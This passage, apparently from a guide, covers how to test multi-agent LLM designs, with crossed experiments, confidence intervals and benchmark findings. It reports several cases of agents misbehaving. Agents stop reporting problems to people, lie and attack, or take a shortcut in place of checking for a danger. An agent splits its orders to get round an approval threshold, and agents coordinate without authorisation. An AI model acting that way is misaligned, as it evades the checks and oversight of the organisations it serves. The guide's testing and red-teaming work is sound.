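A penalty also works only if someone can observe the harm and trace it to an agent, the penalty outweighs the gain, and agents cannot escape it by leaving or returning under a new name. Rules are also useful against collusion among sellers, because a charge can include harm to customers, which a collective goal for the sellers would leave out.

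A collective goal suits a single owner whose agents do work that is hard to observe or specify. It also avoids the need for monitoring and the harm from overly strict penalties. But the owner can combine a collective goal with rules, for example by giving its agents a shared goal for the quality of the program and a firm limit on the computing time each may use. If outside agents can join later, the owner should set the limits before they arrive.

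## Testing whether the chosen design reduces harm

A design that works in theory can still fail if agents ignore their goals or find a way around the rules. The designer should compare it with the alternatives before relying on it.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a company's agents draw on a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. Each agent has its own goal and private data, and the company is considering switching to a collective goal and shared data. If it makes both changes at once and sees fewer collapses, it won't know which change helped. One may have done harm that the other outweighed.

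A crossed experiment tests all four combinations of goals and data while keeping the models, tools, resource and number of agents the same. The table shows invented results for 30 runs of each combination.

| | Private data | Shared data |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual goals** | 9 collapses | 12 collapses |
| **Collective goal** | 8 collapses | 3 collapses |

If the company had compared only its present design and the one that changes both, it would have seen collapses fall from 9 to 3. It might then have shared data elsewhere among agents with individual goals, although the table contains no evidence that this would help.

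To find the effect of the goal alone, the company can compare the two designs with shared data. The resource collapsed in 12 of 30 runs (40%) with individual goals and in 3 of 30 (10%) with a collective goal, a difference of 30 percentage points. The uncertainty is:

standard error = √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 30 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.105

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 9 to 51 points. A method better suited to small counts gives 8 to 49. Fisher's exact test gives about a 1.5% probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the goal made no difference.

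The company can reasonably conclude that, with shared data, the collective goal reduces collapses in this simulation. It can't say precisely by how much, or assume the same benefit with private data, other models or real work.

Thirty runs per combination are also too few to show whether the collective goal works better with shared data. It prevented nine collapses with shared data and one with private data, a gap of 27 percentage points. The 95% interval for that gap is wide, from −4 to 57, because it combines the uncertainty of all four results. The company would need about 80 runs per combination for a good chance of confirming a gap of this size. Rounds within a run don't count as separate runs, because each round depends on the ones before it.

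The main experiment in *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) changed two things at once. It compared groups of five agents that communicated in text with groups of three that used images. The researchers then tested both group sizes with both kinds of message. With either kind, groups of five became more alike and groups of three did not, so group size had an effect of its own.

The designer should also check that agents act on the goals in their prompts. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tests this by telling all the agents to maximise the group's revenue and letting them send information at no cost to themselves. An agent that withholds information has failed to act on the group goal, because withholding it does not protect the agent's own revenue.

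### What crossed experiments have found

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) tested individual and collective goals, each with and without discussion. Five small language models acted as agents, spending energy whenever they wrote and earning it by answering exam questions. An agent that ran out shut down until another donated some. One sentence in the prompt told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. In the runs with discussion, the agents recommended actions to one another before acting. The table shows the average number of collisions per run. A collision occurred when several agents chose the same question and had to split any reward.

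| Goal | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Own energy | 12.8 | 21.0 |
| Group's energy | 8.6 | 21.4 |

The group goal appears to help only when agents can discuss their plans, but with five runs per condition, the gap between 12.8 and 8.6 could be due to chance. Discussion also used energy, so more agents shut down, leaving fewer to collide. Per 100 attempts at a question, agents that could talk had roughly 12 collisions under individual goals and 9 under the group goal, while agents that could not talk had roughly 16 under either. Discussion still reduced collisions, but by less than the table suggests.

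The effect of communication can also reverse when the incentives change. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four models play a public goods game with punishment, with or without one-word messages.

| Multiplier | Messages | Contributions | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
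| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At the lower multiplier, agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment, so the group contributed more but ended up poorer. At the higher multiplier, an agent in a group of four loses nothing by contributing. A designer who tested only one multiplier could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* found a similar pattern over 1,080 runs of six games, each played by ten copies of the same small model. The researchers varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see. More information tended to help or make no difference in the three games where individual and group interests roughly agreed, but it tended to hurt in the three games with free-riding or crowding. In the public goods game, the group did best when agents saw none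 of the others' past choices. The games differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a test that changes the goal within one game, but it is a good reason to test goals together with the data agents see.

### What to measure

Hansen and colleagues' group goal looks worse if we count shutdowns. With individual goals, the three smaller models never ran out of energy. With the group goal, one of them shut down in two of the five runs, and another shut down in one run. They had donated energy to larger models that used it less efficiently.

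A test should record at least these results:

- the group's result, such as total output and whether the shared resource survives
- the worst-off agent's result, which an average can hide
- effects on outsiders, such as the prices that customers pay
- whether agents still report problems to people, since Avalon-M1's agents almost stopped doing so in two of three scenarios while still refusing to do harm.

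To measure reporting, the designer can plant a known problem in half of the runs and count both the reports and the false alarms.

The designer should decide in advance which measure matters most and how bad the others may get. At the usual 5% significance level, a new design that changes nothing still has a 5% chance of appearing to change any given measure. With four independent measures, the chance that at least one appears to change is about 19%.

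A single measure can miss a large change in behaviour. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), average survival stayed at 55% when agents could see their neighbours' resources, but attacks almost tripled and the share of the environment that survived rose from 3.5% to 22.6%. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the designer wants to protect.

A good result may also depend on a shortcut. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, agents could pay to check for a hidden danger and then warn a colleague. Better prompts raised one model's team success from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The prompts relied on a pattern in the game, where the option that looked most valuable was the unsafe one. Success dropped to 12.5% when the researchers removed the pattern and to zero when they reversed it. Recording whether agents checked, warned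 and used the warnings would reveal such a shortcut before conditions changed.

It also helps to include a condition without the suspected cause. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares scarcity with abundance for this reason. If a harm is just as common under abundance, competition for a scarce resource is probably not the cause.

### Selfish agents, newcomers and group size

A group that cooperates well may cope with one selfish agent but not with several. The shared resource in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) makes this easy to calculate. In each round, the agents harvest and the stock then regrows, up to a fixed capacity:

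stock left = stock × share of agents that hold back ÷ 2

next stock = stock left + 2 × stock left × (1 − stock left ÷ capacity)

If every agent holds back, half of a full stock remains, and the stock then regrows completely. The next table shows where the stock settles when ten agents never change their behaviour.

| Selfish agents | Long-run stock, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
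| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 or more | 0% |

A test with one selfish agent would make this system look robust. The designer should keep adding selfish agents until the system fails, much as Hogg and Jennings did with their fire chiefs. A calculation like this one cannot replace the test, because real agents may respond to selfish ones by punishing them or becoming selfish themselves.

A new agent can disrupt a team's cooperation without being selfish. In a four-player stag hunt, Madmoun and Lahlou found that groups of four different models never cooperated without messages, while groups of two same-family pairs cooperated 52.2% of the time. With a one-word message, these rates rose to 96.7% and 100%. A team of copies that coordinates without messages may therefore need a way to communicate before a different model joins.

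A newcomer may also bring unhelpful lessons from elsewhere. Madmoun and Lahlou gave agents written lessons from earlier games, most of which were short and rewarded defection. Average payoffs in a later game were 27.4% lower than without any earlier games. Agents that played the same earlier games but received neutral advice did much better, so the lessons seem to have been the problem. Designers should test newcomers both with and without their old memories.

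The effects of group size are hard to predict from one or two tests. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that a group's shared biases change non-linearly with its size, and that the pattern differs between models. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that groups of five did not score reliably better than groups of three on a reasoning task, although agents in the larger groups that started with a wrong answer corrected it slightly more often (38.7% against 35.1%). Designers should test sizes above and below the one they plan to use. Adding agents also leaves less of a fixed resource for each one, so designers should test the larger group twice, once with the same total resource and once with the same amount per agent.

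### Choosing a model with GT-HarmBench

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models behave in dangerous situations that involve another decision-maker. It can help a designer choose a model, though it doesn't compare collective and individual goals. Cobben, Huang and colleagues matched risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI, to six simple two-player games. They turned each match into a realistic scenario and refined the results. Human reviewers largely agreed that the scenarios kept the structure of their games.

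In one social dilemma scenario, a defence minister and a rival must each choose between limits on autonomous weapons and faster development. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose faster development.

The first version of the benchmark had 2,009 scenarios and the revised version has 1,535. Each of 15 frontier models played against a copy of itself, and a run counted as a success only if the two choices produced the best total result. Success rates averaged 62% in the first version and 61% in the revised one. In the revised version, the average for dilemmas like the weapons scenario was only 47%. In the first version, average scores ranged from 35% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have replaced most of the 15 models tested, so a designer should rerun the test on the models under consideration.

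Cobben and colleagues also added five kinds of arrangement to the scenarios: messages, binding commitments, penalties, side payments and a trusted mediator that privately recommends an action to each side. All five raised the average success rate across six models, by amounts ranging from 3 percentage points for binding commitments to 31 for the mediator. The paper's first version had reported gains of 14–18%. Recommending the best action is close to telling the models what to choose, so some of the mediator's benefit may come from the models simply following instructions.

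Two of the arrangements did harm in Chicken, a game in which two rivals crash unless one gives way. When models learned that the other side would give way, they often went straight ahead. Crashes rose from 6% of runs to 38% with commitments and 26% with messages.

Success also depended on how the games were presented. Adding numerical payoffs to the weapons-type dilemmas and Chicken lowered it by 10.6 points, and shuffling the options in a coordination game lowered it by 10.5. Designers should therefore write tests in the language agents will encounter in use and vary the order of the options. They should also test different models together, since pairs of different models scored 6 points lower on average than pairs of the same model, and most of that loss fell on the most cooperative models.

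### From simulation to release

For organisations that control all their own agents, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommended four stages of testing in 2025:

1. **Simulation:** simple scenarios give early clues about how the agents interact.
2. **Sandbox:** the agents work under realistic conditions but cannot affect real systems.
3. **Pilot:** the agents do real work on a small scale, with extra controls and closer human oversight.
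4. **Full release:** people monitor for known failures and have ways to discover new ones.

Each stage allows more harm if something goes wrong, so the aim is to find failures while they are still minor and reversible. If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the organisation should find out why before continuing.

Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer with one agent that keeps goods in stock and another that conserves cash. The cash agent introduces an approval threshold for large orders, and the stock agent responds by splitting its orders into amounts of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts. A simulation could expose this if it measures the retailer's profit as well as the agents' targets and covers several months, because a shorter test might end before the agents adapt to each other.

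No simulation can show that agents will behave the same way after release. Simulated agents usually have fewer tools, cleaner information and less time together than deployed ones. Making a simulation more realistic helps only up to a point, because a complex simulation is harder to match to a particular workplace.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less trustworthy simulation. With a factor of 3, the 10% collapse rate from the crossed experiment becomes 30%. Choosing the factor requires judgement. The method also doesn't work when the simulation produces no failures, since any multiple of zero is zero, even though thirty runs without a collapse are compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

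It can take many ordinary runs to find a rare failure. Reid and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. They might give two agents contradictory goals, withhold a vital fact from one, cut off access to a tool or insert a faulty agent. The testers should be independent of the developers, who have deadlines to meet. If a language model checks the logs for signs of trouble, people should review a sample of its judgements.

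A successful pilot can also mislead, because closer supervision during the pilot may hide problems that appear when people supervise the system less. The organisation should reduce supervision gradually and compare the results with those of a single agent, the system's own early performance and, where possible, a human team.

Monitoring should cover contact between agents that have no task in common. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that separately run OpenAI agents coordinated without authorisation in mid-2026. This is evidence that the goals people assign to agents do not fully determine how the agents act as a group.

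Even a seemingly minor change to a prompt, a tool or the underlying model can alter how the whole group behaves. Reid and colleagues advise treating the result as a different agent, so the organisation should repeat the relevant tests before releasing it.
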